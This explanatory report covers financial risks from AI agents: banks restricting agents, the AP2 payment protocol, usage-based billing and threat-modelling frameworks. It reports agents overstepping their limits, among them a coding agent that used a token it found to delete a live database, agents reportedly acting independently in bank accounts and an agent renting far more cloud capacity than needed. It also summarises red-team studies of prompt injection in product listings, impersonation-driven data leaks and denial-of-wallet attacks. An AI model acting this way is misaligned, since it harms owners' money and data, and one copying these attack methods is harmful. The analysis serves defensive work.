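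If the token had covered only domains, the agent's request would have failed with an error. Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have had such a token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource, and that every one was "effectively root", meaning it had full administrative power. He was wrong about environments and resources. Abdelwahab lists separate tokens for an account, a workspace and a project, and project tokens can apply to a single environment.

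Crane seems to have a point about operations. These tokens differ in where they work, and Abdelwahab mentions detailed permissions only for OAuth, which Railway intended for outside apps. A project token for managing the live site's domains might therefore have been able to delete the site's database too. Using one would at least have protected PocketOS's other projects.

Railway's deletion rules made the mistake much harder to reverse. Railway waited 48 hours before carrying out deletions made on its dashboard, but not those made through its API. With that delay, Crane could have undone the deletion the same afternoon. Another customer had already lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's support forum, that the delay didn't cover the API. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the delay to API deletions and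 to the backups.

Keeping backups beside the original data was a separate fault. It left Crane with only a three-month-old copy when he needed one from that morning, though it didn't cause the deletion. The disaster backups eventually saved the records, so the lasting harm was mostly disruption and a weekend of emergency work. Crane doesn't give a figure for the loss in his post.

### Agents in US bank accounts

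Crane didn't know how much his token could do, but people generally know what a bank password allows. Whoever holds it can usually see the balances, pay people and change the contact details. In the autumn of 2026, US banks found that customers were giving their passwords to agents.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, published by Axios on 22 October, that major banks were detecting outside agents in customers' accounts. The customer had generally supplied the login and agreed to the access. Most banks require customers to log in themselves, so these agents did not have the bank's permission. Mills also reported that some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of the user's instructions.

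The reports of agents acting independently are the most alarming part of the story and the least well supported. Mills relies on unnamed sources for them, describes no particular case and gives no figure for losses. Mills also reports that many banks can't tell whether the user directed an agent's activity. A bank sees a login and a series of clicks, but not the customer's instructions to the agent. Unless the customer complains, it has little basis for deciding that the agent acted alone. The bank may be unable to distinguish an agent moving savings at its user's request from one that misunderstood the request, or either of them from the user.

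A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Axios that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". This contradicts the rest of the Axios report less directly than it seems to, because an agent with a customer's password can break a bank's rules without being rogue. Mills's sources say that Morgan Stanley has begun blocking outside agents anyway.

Richard Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, gave one of the few indications of scale. He receives a daily count of blocked agents and said that "it's not many", according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). He thinks this is because few people use agents for their finances. However, Schwab can count only the agents it recognises, so the count leaves out any that passed for customers.

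The restrictions vary, as Mills, Dunya News and Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, report.

| Institution | Restriction on outside agents | Stated reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Citi | No logins or transactions, though customers can share read-only data with certain services | To protect accounts and information |
| Bank of America | Limited access to deposits, and a person should approve money leaving an account | Until it has protocols for who is liable |
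| JPMorgan Chase | No access to client accounts | Until its own protective tools are ready |
| Morgan Stanley | No access to its platforms | None reported |
| Charles Schwab | No unauthorised agents | To control authentication and the customer's experience |

PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that banks' common position is to let agents see accounts but not move money on their own. Banks already give budgeting apps such as Quicken read-only access, and Mills reports that most have allowed agents the same access or are moving toward it. A misled agent with this access could still expose private information, but it couldn't make a transfer.

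The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents away from deposits. Albu cites a report in which the chief economist of Apollo, an investment company, warned that agents could move household cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. The average US checking account pays 0.1%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined earnings. An agent that moved this money would benefit its user. The banks' security concerns may be sincere, but a ban on transfers also protects their cheap funding, whether or not agents are dangerous.

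Customers who ignore the rules may find it hard to get money back after a mistake. Dunya News cites a person in the industry, but no named bank, as saying that a transaction cannot count as unauthorised if the customer shared the credentials. Collins (2026), in *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords*, reported that by late October the bank was telling customers to stop giving agents their passwords. Albu writes that officials think the law may need clarifying on how a customer authorises an agent to make payments and who is liable when a payment goes wrong.

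## How purchases and transfers go wrong

An agent normally makes a purchase in five stages. It works out what the user wants (the intent), chooses a seller, fills a cart, obtains authorisation and pays. By the end, the item, the amount, the recipient, the timing or the number of payments may differ from what the user wanted. The user's bank sees only the last part, and a payment for the wrong thing usually looks like any other.

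### From the request to settlement

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a guide to the payment protocol that Google introduced for agents, gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale. The user wants seats close to the main stage and doesn't want to spend more than $1,000. The agent has to decide what counts as close and whether the limit includes booking fees. If it misjudges what the user meant, the user will get the wrong tickets even if every later step goes smoothly.

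The agent's choice of seller determines who receives the money. The venue's box office and several resale sites may offer similar seats at different prices, and some sites may have no tickets at all. The agent relies largely on what sellers publish about themselves, though every seller wants the sale.

The agent sets the item and the amount when it fills the cart. It can pick tickets for the wrong night or one ticket too many. The shop may also add insurance or a trial membership that a person would remove, and if the membership renews every month, one purchase leads to repeated payments.

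Users authorise purchases either on the spot or by setting limits in advance. A user who approves the purchase at checkout may still not notice that the tickets are for the wrong night, just as the parent missed the wrong shoe size, because the total looks right. An agent with advance approval may also buy tickets that go on sale weeks later, when the user has made other plans.

Finally, the payment rail moves the money. An agent that never receives the confirmation may pay again. With a card, settlement (when the seller gets the money) often comes a day or more after authorisation, which leaves some time to notice an error. On a blockchain, settlement can take seconds.

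A transfer has fewer stages than a purchase and fewer chances to catch a mistake. Suppose an agent pays a plumber's invoice from the user's bank account. There is no cart to check, and no shop has a record of what the user ordered. The agent copies the account number and amount from the invoice, and the bank may well send the money even if the invoice is forged or the user has already paid it.

### What an agent can do with each payment method

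The payment method determines how far a mistake can go.

| Method | What the agent can do | Usual limits |
|---|---|---|
| Saved card | Buy from the shop that stores the card or, if the agent has the card details, from any business that accepts it | The card's spending limit and the issuer's fraud checks |
| Bank login | See the accounts, pay people and businesses, and add new recipients | The bank's transfer limits and security checks |
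| Delegated token | Pay on the terms attached to the token | The amount, seller or expiry date in those terms |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | Send anything in the wallet to any address | None, unless the owner adds some |

A card saved at one shop is much safer than card details the agent can type in anywhere, although people may think of both as "giving the agent my card". A bank login gives the agent more access than either. US banks found agents in customers' accounts, and some had attempted transactions that violated the banks' policies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*.

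Card companies prefer to give agents delegated tokens. Visa's *Security and Trust* describes tokens that replace the card details and work only for a particular agent. A thief who copied such a token should be unable to spend with it, but the authorized agent can still use it to buy the wrong thing.

The owner of a cryptocurrency wallet has to set its transfer limits. Lobstar Wilde could give away its entire holding of a token because nothing capped the size of a transfer.

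In the concert ticket example, a token worth $1,000 would limit the loss to $1,000, while a bank login could expose the user's savings. But the agent could buy seats for the wrong night with any of the four methods.

### How AP2 records a purchase

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for signing in without passwords. Andrew Shikiar, the alliance's chief executive, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that purchases by agents need proof that a person authorised them and set their limits.

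AP2 provides this proof through mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorised the agent to buy or pay. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two kinds. A checkout mandate identifies the goods and goes to the seller. A payment mandate lists the recipient, amount and payment method, and goes to the companies that handle the money. These include the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which holds the user's payment details.

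When the user is present, the purchase works like this:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the seller signs it as a commitment to fulfil the order.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model involved.
3. The trusted surface shows the mandates to the user, who confirms them, for instance with a fingerprint. It then signs them.
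4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a token for this purchase.
5. The seller checks the checkout mandate against the cart and takes the payment.

The user can also approve a purchase in advance through "open" mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished cart. The agent later finds something within those limits and completes "closed" mandates for the exact purchase. The seller and the credential provider receive both versions and check one against the other.

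| Mandate | What it records | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, user present | The exact cart and payment | The trusted surface, after the user confirms |
| Open | Limits on a future purchase | The trusted surface, after the user confirms |
| Closed, user absent | The exact cart and payment | The agent, with its own key |

An open mandate can limit the agent to certain items, quantities and sellers, and set a price range, a total budget and a range of payment dates. It can also allow repeat payments, up to a maximum number and a maximum frequency, such as once a month. In one example from AP2, the user wants a pair of shoes in either of two styles and a pair of socks. A cart with both styles of shoe fails the check, and so does one without the socks.

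AP2 also has a rule against paying twice. An agent that has presented an open mandate may not present another until it receives a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. If the connection drops and no receipt arrives, the agent has to wait. But this rule applies to the shopping agent, which AP2 treats as a potential attacker. A budget or a maximum number of payments gives stronger protection because other companies check it.

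AP2 suits purchases better than transfers because its mandates depend on a cart signed by the seller, and a user who sends rent to a landlord has no such cart. The developers designed the first version for cards and other methods in which the seller collects the money, and they plan to add bank transfers, in which the payer sends it.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a code that software computes from a document with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that document. AP2 also puts a fingerprint of the seller's cart, a short code that changes if anyone alters the cart, in both closed mandates. If a seller raised the price after the user approved it, the fingerprints would no longer match. The same check would stop anyone from using the approval for one cart to pay for another.

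AP2 accepts signatures made with the user's own key or by a trusted agent provider, a company that supplies agents. A provider's signature shows that the provider vouches for the user's approval, which is weaker evidence than a signature from a key that only the user controls. One company may play several or all of the roles in a purchase, so the same provider can run both the agent and the screen that checks it.

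Even a signature from the user's own key proves only that the user approved the mandate, not that the agent based it on sound information. The agent decides what the user wants and then drafts the mandate, and the AP2 specification treats how the agent decides as "outside of the scope". The parent in the school-shoe example could have signed a valid mandate for the wrong size and the old address. In a dispute, that mandate might help the shop more than the parent.

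The concert tickets show how this can happen even with strict limits. AP2's standard limits identify goods by product number and cannot express "close to the main stage". Developers can define new kinds of limit, but otherwise the agent has to turn the request into a list of acceptable tickets. If the list includes seats behind a pillar, the seller will find that a purchase of those seats matches the mandate.

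AP2 includes two safeguards against this. Before a user leaves an agent to shop alone, the agent must repeat back what it thinks the user wants. A seller that isn't sure it can meet the request can also require the user to return and confirm. Both help, but they rely on the user noticing the mistake. The documentation claims that signed proof of intent "directly addresses" the risk that an agent misinterprets its user. That seems too strong, because the signature stops the agent from departing from what the user approved, but the mandate may already contain the misunderstanding.

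The documentation for the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a set of rules for online shopping that works with AP2, makes more limited claims. It describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds.

### The *Whispers of Wealth* experiments

In *Whispers of Wealth* (January 2026), Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta tested whether an attacker could exploit this gap. They built a shopping system on an earlier version of AP2 and then attacked it, a method called red-teaming. The system had four agents: one to serve the shopper, one to represent the seller, one to process payments and one to hold users' payment details. All four used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025.

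The researchers ran ten trials without an attack and ten with each of two attacks, all with made-up customer data. In every trial, the user asked for outdoor basketball shoes. Without an attack, the agent recommended suitable products every time.

In the first attack, a dishonest seller planted instructions in a product description to get the product ranked first. This worked in all ten trials. In six of them, the top product clearly conflicted with the user's requirements, such as a preferred brand. In the other four, it partly matched the request, so it is harder to tell how much the planted text affected the ranking. The mandates remained valid because the seller never tampered with them.

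Debi and colleagues measured rankings, not completed purchases. The user still had to approve the cart and might have noticed the wrong brand. The four less clear cases may be more worrying in practice, because a shopper has little reason to question a product that roughly fits the request.

In the second attack, a malicious user tried to persuade the system to reveal another customer's data. The system did so in two of ten trials and made a partial attempt in three more. In a typical failure, the user claimed to be someone else, and the system retrieved that person's data without checking the claim.

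The ranking attack is better evidence of a gap in AP2 than the data leak, because AP2 doesn't govern how an agent compares products. The data leak seems to be mainly a fault in the system the researchers built, which let a language model decide whose data to release. Version 0.2 of AP2 requires the credential provider to verify in ordinary code that the agent may use a payment credential. A system that applied this rule to all customer data should refuse the request, however persuasive it was.

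The percentages can't be applied to commercial shopping agents, because the researchers tested only one system of their own, with one model, one shopping request and attacks they wrote by hand. Ten trials also give only a rough estimate, since two leaks in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 3% and 56%. A company with a newer model and good filters might resist attacks much better, while an attacker who kept refining the text might succeed more often than the researchers did. Still, the study found six clear successes, and one is enough to show that a manipulated choice can lead to a valid mandate.

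The researchers may have had to build their own system. In early 2026, Mao and colleagues still described AP2 as a research proposal with no widely adopted reference implementation.

### x402 and payments between programs

Agents can make some payments without a cart or approval screen. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase started x402, a protocol that builds payment into an ordinary web request. It is named after 402, the web's status code for "Payment Required". Mao and colleagues describe an agent asking a server for something such as a data feed, and the server replying with the code and machine-readable payment instructions. The agent then pays and repeats its request. It doesn't need an account with the seller, and no person has to approve the payment.

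This is convenient for small purchases that a person wouldn't want to approve one at a time. But the seller's server supplies the payment instructions, and the agent decides whether to follow them. Unless the owner has set limits, nobody else checks whether the price is reasonable or whether the agent has already bought the same data. Small payments can then add up, as with any usage-based bill.

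Developers can use x402 together with AP2's limits, and AP2 offers sample code for an agent that pays through x402 while its user is away. By early 2026, x402 had some early users but was not yet a formal standard. The Machine Payments Protocol, which Stripe developed with the payments blockchain Tempo, was further along and works similarly. It also supports sessions in which the agent pays as it goes.

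Neither method guarantees that the agent gets what it paid for. The Agent Commerce Protocol, from the blockchain platform Virtuals Protocol, tries to solve this by holding the money in escrow until another agent judges the delivery. This protects the buyer from a seller who delivers nothing, but Mao and colleagues point out that the judging agent becomes a new target for attackers.

### The six banks' warning

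On 22 September 2026, six banks warned that agents could increase the risk of scams, fraud and privacy breaches in online shopping. They were NatWest, Bank of America, Capital One, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank. The banks found customers enthusiastic about shopping through agents and wanted to make it possible, but thought the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections (The Express Tribune, *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks*, 2026, carrying a Reuters report).

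The banks reported that customers feared an agent might buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose their money to a scam. Customers also didn't know whether AI would act in their interests, whether they would be protected or who could help them.

They also described two risks in how agents handle payments. An agent may ask for a customer's card details and type them into a website, which gives up the protection of a token tied to one agent or purchase. An agent may also steer the customer towards a payment method with weaker protections, and the customer may not notice until something goes wrong. The banks have a commercial interest in this second risk, since they lose business when customers stop using their cards.

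Payment companies had begun work on some of these problems before the warning. In August, about two dozen firms, including Visa, Mastercard and the stablecoin company Rain, formed a group to standardise authorisation for agent payments (Adams, 2026, *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*). (A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value.) Five days before the banks spoke out, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reported that Visa and Mastercard had released products to manage the risks from agents and were working with the payments company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol.

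Pizzolato (2026) observed in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that the banks were calling for standards while other companies were already moving ahead with the technology. At least one of the six banks had taken part in that work. Mastercard reports that Australia's first purchases through its Agent Pay system were cinema tickets, bought with a Commonwealth Bank debit card.

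The banks planned to discuss several proposals with policymakers. Companies would have to disclose when an agent is involved in a transaction, protect customers' data, and explain more about how agents make decisions. Customers and shops would be free to choose among services, and different systems would work together.

The banks also want an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer gave the agent, and what happened before and after the payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). AP2's mandates and receipts already cover much of this, but they have no standard field for the customer's original request. If that request were recorded, an investigator could compare it with what the agent put in the mandate and see whether the agent had misunderstood. But keeping it would reduce customers'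 privacy, and AP2 lists users' conversations with their agents among the information it aims to protect.

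## How usage-based bills grow

An agent without a payment card can still spend its owner's money by using services that charge by usage, such as rented servers. The owner agrees to pay when opening the account, and from then on any program with the right credential can add to the bill.

Language model providers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one. These tokens are unrelated to access tokens or cryptocurrency. Providers set one price for the text a customer sends to the model (input) and another for the text the model writes (output).

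### Why long sessions cost so much

A language model stores nothing between calls, so each new call has to include the earlier conversation, and the provider charges for that text again. A long web page that an agent opens at the start of a job can therefore add to the cost of every later step.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for the total. Suppose the agent starts with an input of P tokens, makes N calls to the model, and gets a tool result of T tokens between one call and the next. Its total input is:

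N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

The second part grows fastest, because the first result goes into N − 1 later calls, the second into N − 2, and so on. The table shows an invented example with a starting input of 2,000 tokens, results of 1,000 tokens and a price of $3 per million input tokens.

| Calls | Input if the provider charged for each result once | Actual input | Cost of actual input |
|---|---|---|---|
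| 10 | 29,000 tokens | 65,000 tokens | $0.20 |
| 20 | 59,000 tokens | 230,000 tokens | $0.69 |
| 40 | 119,000 tokens | 860,000 tokens | $2.58 |

In a long session, doubling the number of calls almost quadruples the total input. The formula leaves out the model's own replies, which also accumulate. Zhang and colleagues calculate the cost by multiplying each call's input and output tokens by their prices and adding up the results. The real bill may be lower because some providers discount text they have recently processed.

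In a small test on GPT-5.5, token counts closely matched the formula. The researchers gave an agent a document search tool and added 400 unnecessary tokens to the first result only. Each of the next three calls was about 400 tokens longer than in a normal session. When every result had the extra text, the excess rose from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214.

### Running up someone else's bill

In a denial-of-wallet attack, the attacker deliberately runs up the victim's bill. Zhang and colleagues trace the term to a 2021 paper on serverless computing, a kind of cloud service that charges for each use, and apply it to agents.

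The attacker controls a remote service that the agent's owner has already approved, such as a document search, so a list of approved services doesn't block the attack. When the agent calls the service for an ordinary request, the attacker returns altered results that make later calls longer or more numerous. The attacker doesn't need the victim's password or access to the victim's computer. The altered results may include planted instructions, as in other prompt injection, but the agent can still finish the user's task correctly.

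The researchers tested six kinds of attack on six families of models, including GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3. The 243 sessions also included ordinary sessions without an attack. These models are well behind current ones. The results look very different depending on the comparison.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| A session's total input and its own first call | Up to 14,293 times as much |
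| The costliest attack session and the costliest ordinary one | $3.40 and 2.5 cents |
| Attacked and ordinary versions of the same four-turn task | From 12% cheaper to 31% dearer |
| Keeping old results in full, and deleting or summarising them | 21% to 36% dearer |

The figure of 14,293 is the least useful for estimating a loss because it compares a whole session with its first call, which can be very short. Ordinary sessions also have ratios well above 1, with medians between 24 and 55 in five of the six families. The dollar figures are closer to a real bill, but only nine ordinary sessions had prices, and those involved a different task.

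The four-turn test is the fairest comparison because the task and the number of turns were the same, but fixing the number of turns also removed most of the danger. Across the main tests, attacks that kept the agent working for more turns tended to produce far more input, which is consistent with the formula. A 31% increase is therefore a reasonable estimate for a short job but probably far too low for an agent that nobody stops.

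Other researchers report bigger increases with different methods. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a malicious tool server to multiply the cost of a single query by up to 658, which would turn a one-cent query into a $6.58 one. This is close to a worst case, because they searched automatically for the most expensive results that still let the agent complete its task. Zhang and colleagues also cite a test on OpenClaw, in a realistic setup, where a malicious add-on multiplied token use by six or seven.

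Zhang and colleagues did not estimate how common such attacks are, or explain how an attacker would gain control of an approved service and why anyone would bother. The motive is unclear because the money goes to the model provider, not the attacker. Someone who controls a trusted service might earn more by stealing data.

### Defences against growing sessions

The defence in *Persistent Billable State* is ordinary software that runs before each call to the model. It limits the size of the input, how fast the input grows, the number of tool calls and the total cost. When the researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks, the software stopped all of them at each of three settings. Because recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, the researchers also built six sequences to stay below the growth limit, and one of the other limits caught each of them. Of 25 live attacks, the software stopped 23,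 and a service's own size limit blocked the other two.

Limits on tool calls can also stop legitimate work. In one test, a limit at its middle setting interrupted all 60 of the longer jobs, which each needed 8 to 12 steps. After the researchers changed the rule to allow more calls as long as the input wasn't growing suspiciously, it interrupted none of them.

Software can also shorten old results before sending them again. Deleting them removes the most text, but the agent may need them later. On 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, agents completed only 2 with each of two providers when the software deleted those results. When it replaced them with short summaries, agents completed 10 tasks with one provider and 11 with the other.

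Few tool developers seem to include such limits. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 public projects for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Only 17 had any of the four safeguards, and one limited cost. Agents that use the other projects may still be protected, because an owner can set limits elsewhere. The maintainers of the protocol's Python toolkit told the researchers that the application running the agent should control what goes back to the model.

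### Runaway bills without an attacker

Accidental overspending is much better documented than denial-of-wallet attacks on agents. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of overspending from 2023 to 2026, taken from public GitHub reports on 21 software projects for building agents. A typical fault is a retry loop that costs a few cents per attempt and adds up to thousands of dollars. The cases show that the problem recurs across unrelated projects, but they can't be used to estimate what share of agents have it, because Khan searched only for overspending.

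In May 2026, an agent ran up a $6,531 cloud bill in 24 hours (Wiggers, *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, InfoQ, 2026). Its operator had given it full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyist computer network. Most machines on DN42 are small rented servers, but the agent rented far more computing power than the job needed. The deadline may have encouraged this, and because the agent had full access, nothing in the account prevented it.

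The main account is *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, by the network engineer Lan Tian (2026), who had to deduce what the agent and its operator intended. The post is filed under "Fun", so "bankrupted" may not be literal. It also describes gaslighting the agent and wasting its outgoing traffic, which cloud companies often charge for, so the loss may not have been purely accidental.

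Large companies can lose far more because they are used to large bills. Amazon spent $1.8 million on a job that used Claude to match author records with product listings, according to *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026). The job went 860% over budget, nobody noticed for five months, and the project failed. Constantin doesn't describe the job as an agent, but an agent that used a model through the company's account would add to the bill in the same way.

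A job that is 860% over budget has cost 9.6 times the planned amount, so the budget was probably about $190,000. If Amazon spent the money evenly over the five months, the job passed its budget after about 16 days. Stopping it then would have saved $1.6 million.

The story comes from the Financial Times, which relied on people who knew about an internal presentation. The presentation also covered a financial auditing tool that cost about $541,000 more than expected. PYMNTS's *Amazon Contends With Unplanned Overspending on AI* reports that a senior employee told the newspaper it was difficult to work out what anything related to AI cost, and that a spokesperson said Amazon was "experimenting, learning and improving". Constantin points out that AWS sells tools for controlling this kind of spending.

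### Why an alert is not a cap

A billing alert tells someone that spending has passed a chosen amount, but the spending continues until that person acts. A hard cap blocks further use once the budget is spent. People can easily confuse the two because the owner sets an amount for both.

Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the billing software company Maxio, was out at dinner when he found that one of his agents had wasted $1,000 in tokens over a weekend, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported for Fortune in *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent*. The agent's prepaid balance did not cap its spending, because Jenkins had set it to charge his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out, according to Churchill (2026) in *The token wallet that refilled itself*. Jenkins found the loss "pretty annoying" but not large.

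Alerts are even less effective when usage figures arrive late. InfoQ reports that cloud billing alerts run about a day behind actual spending. The DN42 agent spent an average of $272 an hour, so it would have passed a $100 threshold in about 22 minutes. With a day's delay, it would have spent roughly another $6,500 before the alert arrived, and the operator would still have had to read the alert and shut the servers down. The delay matters much less when a person forgets to turn off one small server, which is the kind of mistake these alerts were meant to catch.

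A cap that relies on the same late figures will also act a day late. To work properly, it has to count usage as it happens. Khan's version estimates the most that the next model call could cost, sets that amount aside and refuses the call if the budget can't cover it. In 160 live test sessions, it never went over budget and never refused a call it should have allowed. For a single agent, a four-line counter did just as well. The cost limit in *Persistent Billable State* is slightly looser, because it stops the next call only after the total has passed the limit, so the last call can take spending a little over.

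Spending is harder to control when several agents share one budget. Suppose $10 remains and two agents each want to make an $8 call. If both check the balance before either spends, both calls go ahead and the total is $6 over budget. Khan found this kind of fault in 11 of the catalogued cases. A budget counter without protection against this fault overspent in all 30 test runs, while one that let only one agent at a time use the balance never overspent.

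The cost is also hard to estimate in advance because nobody knows how much the model will write. Khan's default method sets aside four to six times what the calls actually cost, which ties up money on a prepaid account. Providers also charge for the hidden reasoning that some models produce, which the usual limit on output length doesn't cover. For these models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's controls.

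A tight cap can waste money too. Zhang and colleagues ran 24 tasks with a fixed budget of 10 cents each, and 13 succeeded. In nine others, the cap stopped the agent after it had completed nine of its ten steps. When they let the budget rise to as much as 16 cents as the agent made verified progress, 22 tasks succeeded. The average cost per attempt rose from 9.9 to 11.3 cents, but the cost per successful task fell from about 18 cents to 12. The test can't show whether checking progress caused the improvement or a flat budget of 16 cents would have done as well.

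## Threat catalogues: listing what could go wrong

Most of the losses described so far were discovered only after they happened. To look for such losses in advance, security teams build a threat model, a structured account of what could go wrong in a system, who or what could cause it, and by what route. They use catalogues of known threats to help fill it in.

### How a threat model begins

Suppose a small firm has an agent that reads invoices in its mailbox, looks up each supplier in the accounting software and pays by bank transfer. The analyst building the threat model first lists the assets, meaning whatever the firm could lose. These include the money in the account, the supplier records and the agent's credentials.

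The next step is to draw a diagram of how data moves. According to Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012), it should show the programs that process data, the places that store it, the outside parties and the flows between them. The firm's diagram would show an invoice going from the supplier to the mailbox and then to the agent, which sends a payment request to the bank.

The analyst then marks the trust boundaries, where data from a less trusted source enters a more trusted part of the system. The mailbox is one, since anyone can email it. The accounting software may be another if suppliers can enter their own bank details. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, advises analysts to treat tool results and messages from other agents as possible entry points too.

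Finally, the analyst decides who or what could cause harm. The source might be a stranger with a forged invoice, a dishonest supplier, an employee or a company that provides one of the agent's tools. The agent belongs on the list too, because it can pay the same invoice twice without any attacker. Analysts can easily overlook it because most threat catalogues concentrate on attackers.

### STRIDE: six classes of threat

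The diagram shows where threats could arise, but the analyst also needs to know which kinds to look for. Microsoft's *STRIDE chart* (2007) says the company used to ask its staff to brainstorm threats from a diagram, but found that this worked much better with some structure. STRIDE provides that structure through six classes of threat, whose initials form the name. The meanings below follow Microsoft's *Threat modeling tool*, and the examples apply them to the firm.

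| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | A stranger poses as a supplier |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | Someone alters a supplier's account number |
| Repudiation | Denying an action one took | An employee denies having approved a payment |
| Information disclosure | Seeing data without permission | The agent reveals bank details in an email |
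| Denial of service | Overwhelming the system | A flood of invoices delays urgent payments |
| Elevation of privilege | Having permissions one shouldn't have | The agent uses an administrator's token |

The analyst considers each class of threat for each part of the diagram. For tampering with the supplier records, for example, the analyst asks who can change an account number and whether anyone would notice.

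STRIDE covers many of the ways an outsider could reach an agent's money. It also draws attention to disputes, where the firm may have to prove who approved a payment. But it fits accidental losses poorly. When the agent Lobstar Wilde gave away its own tokens from its own wallet, the loss didn't clearly belong in any of the six classes. A runaway cloud bill doesn't clearly belong in one either, because the service keeps working while the owner pays for it.

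Schneider, who reviews the security of agent systems, raises a different objection, which is that analysts usually apply STRIDE to one component at a time, while an attack can pass through several components that each seem secure. Schneider's example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft Copilot that could expose private data. The mailbox, document search, language model and tools might all pass separate reviews, because the harm comes from the order in which they act. Schneider recommends applying STRIDE to the whole path as well, but argues from this worked example and doesn't measure how many threats each approach finds.

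### MAESTRO: seven layers of an agent system

Huang (2025) introduced MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome) in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, released through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Huang considers STRIDE a good starting point but thinks it neglects poisoned training data, agents' unpredictable decisions and the ways agents affect one another.

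MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers:

1. the underlying AI model
2. the data it uses
3. the framework for building agents
4. the computers and cloud services that run them
5. evaluation and monitoring
6. security and compliance
7. the wider ecosystem of users, businesses and other agents

The analyst assigns the system's parts to these layers, checks the threats listed for each layer, and looks for threats that cross layers. The analyst then ranks the threats by likelihood and impact, plans defences, and keeps monitoring.

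For the invoice agent, MAESTRO is useful mainly because it covers parts of the system that a payment diagram might omit, such as monitoring. An attacker who can alter the logs could hide a series of false payments.

However, MAESTRO barely covers how a fault leads to financial loss. Huang lists roughly 50 threats but explicitly mentions financial losses in only one, where attackers manipulate the prices agents charge. In another, criminals use a victim's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Huang describes the harm as poorer performance, although the bill could matter more if the victim pays for cloud computing by usage.

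### The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common web security risks, published a list of ten risks for AI agents on 9 December 2025. More than 100 experts and practitioners contributed, and OWASP (2025) calls it a "clear starting point". The risks are goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, memory poisoning, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents.

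This list covers more accidental paths than STRIDE does. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* attributes tool misuse to ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs, and only poisoned inputs require an attacker. The entry on identity and privilege abuse includes agents that unintentionally reuse credentials. The list also covers weak approvals, since Microsoft defines the entry on human trust as abusing that trust to get unsafe approvals or sensitive information.

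The entries overlap, so one event can fit several. The PocketOS deletion, in which a coding agent found a token and used it to delete a live database, could count as tool misuse, privilege abuse or a rogue agent. The owner's choice of entry could affect the fix, since "rogue agent" might lead them to replace the model, while "privilege abuse" would lead them to replace the token.

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announce the list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. They write that the risks are not theoretical, and they name an incident for six of the ten. None of these incidents is a payment that went wrong. The four risks without a named incident include privilege abuse and exploitation of human trust, both of which matter a great deal for payments.

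OWASP also keeps a separate list for applications built on language models. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) reports that "excessive agency", which means giving a model too much power to act, rose from sixth place to third in the list's 2026 edition. This suggests that security specialists are more worried about what models can do, but the small firm can't tell from an industry-wide ranking which risk is greatest in its own system.

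### A catalogue for one payment protocol

General catalogues leave the analyst to work out how each threat would affect a payment. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, August 2026) does this for version 0.2 of AP2, the protocol that records a user's authorisation in signed mandates. It uses MAESTRO to identify threats and describes each one by who acts, where, with what access, for what goal and in what kind of system.

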